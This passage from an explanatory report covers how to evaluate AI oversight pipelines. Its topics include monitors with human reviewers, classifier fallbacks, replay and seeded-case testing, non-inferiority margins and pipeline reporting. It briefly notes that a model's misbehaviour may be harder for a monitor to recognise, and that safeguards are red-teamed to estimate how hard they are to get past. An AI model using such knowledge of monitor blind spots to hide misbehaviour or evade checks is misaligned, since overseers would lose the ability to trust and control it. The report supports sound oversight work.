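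A gradual release can also reveal the effects of load. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), a paper on testing software that manages internet traffic, recommends using the stages of a release to measure how versions affect one another. A developer could raise the new monitor's share of cases from 10% to 50% and then to 100%, and track how reviewers do on cases that both monitors would flag. If reviewers miss more of these as the share rises, the extra load is a likely cause, although something else might have changed at the same time.

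### Testing without exposing people to harm

Some of these experiments would be unacceptable with real cases. For example, no company should let an agent delete a customer's files to find out what would have happened under the default route. Developers have three safer methods, but each leaves something out.

*Replay* runs old cases through a new pipeline. Chatrath and colleagues explain that saved records are enough if the routing decision comes after the AI has finished its work, as when a reviewer checks a completed report. Developers can then try many thresholds on the same records. If a flag changes what the AI does next, developers must run the AI again in a test environment. For example, when Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent tries another approach, and a record of an unblocked session can't show whether that approach would have been safe. Developers can also combine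 replay with real reviewers, as Warren and colleagues did with old mammograms.

In *silent running*, the new monitor runs on live cases but nobody acts on its flags. This shows how many flags reviewers would receive and where the new monitor disagrees with the current one. Kelly and colleagues used it at two London screening services and found far more flags than expected. It can't show how reviewers would respond to the flags, because they never see them.

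*Seeded cases* are known harmful examples that the developer mixes into a live queue, with safeguards that prevent them from taking effect. They test reviewers under their real workload. If reviewers uphold 45 of 60 seeded flags, the estimated uphold rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 84%. The developer should choose seeds that resemble the cases only the new monitor catches, since easier ones would make the flagged route look better than it is. Seeds among the unflagged cases can test the default route in the same way. Seeds must be rare, or they may make reviewers more alert than usual.

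A drop in flags is hard to interpret in any of these tests. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that when OpenAI simulated the model's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model probably behaved better, but there would also be fewer flags if its misbehaviour were harder for the monitor to recognise.

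### How much worse is acceptable

A new pipeline may be worth having even if it prevents no more harm than the old one, for example because it costs less. The developer then needs evidence that it isn't much worse. In a *non-inferiority* test, the developer chooses the largest acceptable increase in harm, called the margin, before seeing the results. The new pipeline passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin.

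The developer can choose the margin by deciding how much of the old monitor's benefit it could accept losing. In the coding example, the old monitor prevented 36 of the 64 harms that would have happened without it. If the developer could accept losing a quarter of that benefit, the margin would be 9 harms per 10,000 actions. The estimated increase of 8 is below the margin, but its confidence interval runs from about 0 to 16, so the new monitor fails the test. The developer can't fix this by raising the margin afterwards.

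A margin stated in percentage points can hide a large number of harms. Warren and colleagues allowed the AI arm's catch rate to be up to 5 points lower than the human arm's. With 723 cancers, an AI arm at that limit would miss cancer in 36 more women, equal to about a tenth of the cancers the human arm recalled. Their result was well within the margin. An average can also hide a small rise in the chance of a catastrophe, so very severe harms need a separate, much stricter margin.

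### How a score for one stage can mislead

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence score, and the simulated pipeline sent low-confidence answers to a reviewer. They used half the questions to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test it. A system qualified if the lower confidence limit for its reliability, including the review, was at least 76%.

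Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of the confidence score | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Answers sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which the system qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 qualified with about a quarter less review because its confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. By the reliability formula, about 84% of its unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy barely correlated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

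No reviewer took part in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, however hard the case. If the true rate were 75%, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified with an estimated reliability of exactly 90% because its pipeline sent every answer to review, which made the estimate equal to the reviewer's assumed accuracy.

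The difference in review rates also depends partly on how many different confidence scores each system used, because a system with only a few scores has few thresholds to choose from. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, but Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold gave much higher reliability than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

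They also show why the final test needs new cases. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of answers to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because the lower confidence limit was 72.5%. Chatrath and colleagues also tried policies over a range of targets, choosing thresholds on the first half of the questions and testing them on the second. When they chose thresholds that only just met the target on the first half, 46% of the policies passed on the second. When they aimed five points higher, 95% passed.

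A monitor's catch rate can also be misleading because some of the harm it catches would not have happened even without the monitor. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that monitors catch a smaller share of the harmful requests a model would answer than of those it would refuse.

### What testers and developers publish now

Some testing tools can already score a model together with its fallback. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers decline a request, Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can send it to Opus 4.8 instead. According to AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model answered and counts the switches in each test case. Without a fallback, a refusal usually scores zero and looks the same as a failed attempt, unless the tester sets Inspect to report refusals as errors. When the fallback answers, Anthropic's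 system doesn't report which kind of classifier declined the request, so testers can't tell whether a biology or a cybersecurity classifier caused the switch.

The scoring method can greatly change a result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with the fallback and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 93.18% and 55.56%. On the company's overall index, they were 75.14% and 74.92%. An average over many subjects can therefore hide a pipeline's poor performance in one of them.

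The article also gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% on tasks that switched to Opus 4.8. The difference doesn't measure the effect of switching, because the two groups contained different tasks. A paired comparison would run the flagged tasks with and without the switch, but outside testers had no access to the version without the classifiers.

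Records of handoffs also matter when something goes wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 58 failed runs by a team of AI agents. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that none of the agents had written. Most of these failures had originally been labeled as a different agent's fault. In a separate analysis of 95 failed runs, a problem was flagged but not fixed in 31%. That figure doesn't measure how often flags work, because the sample excluded runs in which a flag prevented failure.

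Developers' system cards contain parts of a pipeline report. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 gives Terminal-Bench scores for three of the arrangements that a pipeline report needs: the model without its extra classifiers, the model with its fallback, and the fallback alone. But these scores measure usefulness, not harm. The card gives no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, but the model's own responses are only one part of a route.

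Safety cases come closer to measuring the whole pipeline. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. AISI has asked which measures of safeguards should guide decisions about releasing a model, and what level of each is good enough. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers one answer. In its example, a hypothetical developer has testers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then uses a model of how people misuse AI to estimate how much the safeguards discourage misuse, and updates the estimate after release. This gives an estimate of the remaining risk instead of a catch rate. Because the argument covers only misuse, the developer would still need a separate estimate of the harm that mistaken flags do to ordinary users.

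### What a pipeline report should contain

A useful report on an oversight pipeline could be short. It would give:

- the monitor's threshold, the number of flags per reviewer, and a description of both routes;
- whole-pipeline harm with its uncertainty, separately for flagged and unflagged cases and for harmful and harmless ones;
- the same total for each of the five baselines;
- how often the old and new monitors disagree, and the difference in harm between the routes on those cases;
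- how many unflagged cases the developer audited, how it chose them, how many were harmful, and the upper bound on the share missed;
- the shares of true and false flags that reviewers uphold, and how long flags wait, at normal and peak load;
- for a fallback, the share of all requests it handles, including those that follow a flagged one.
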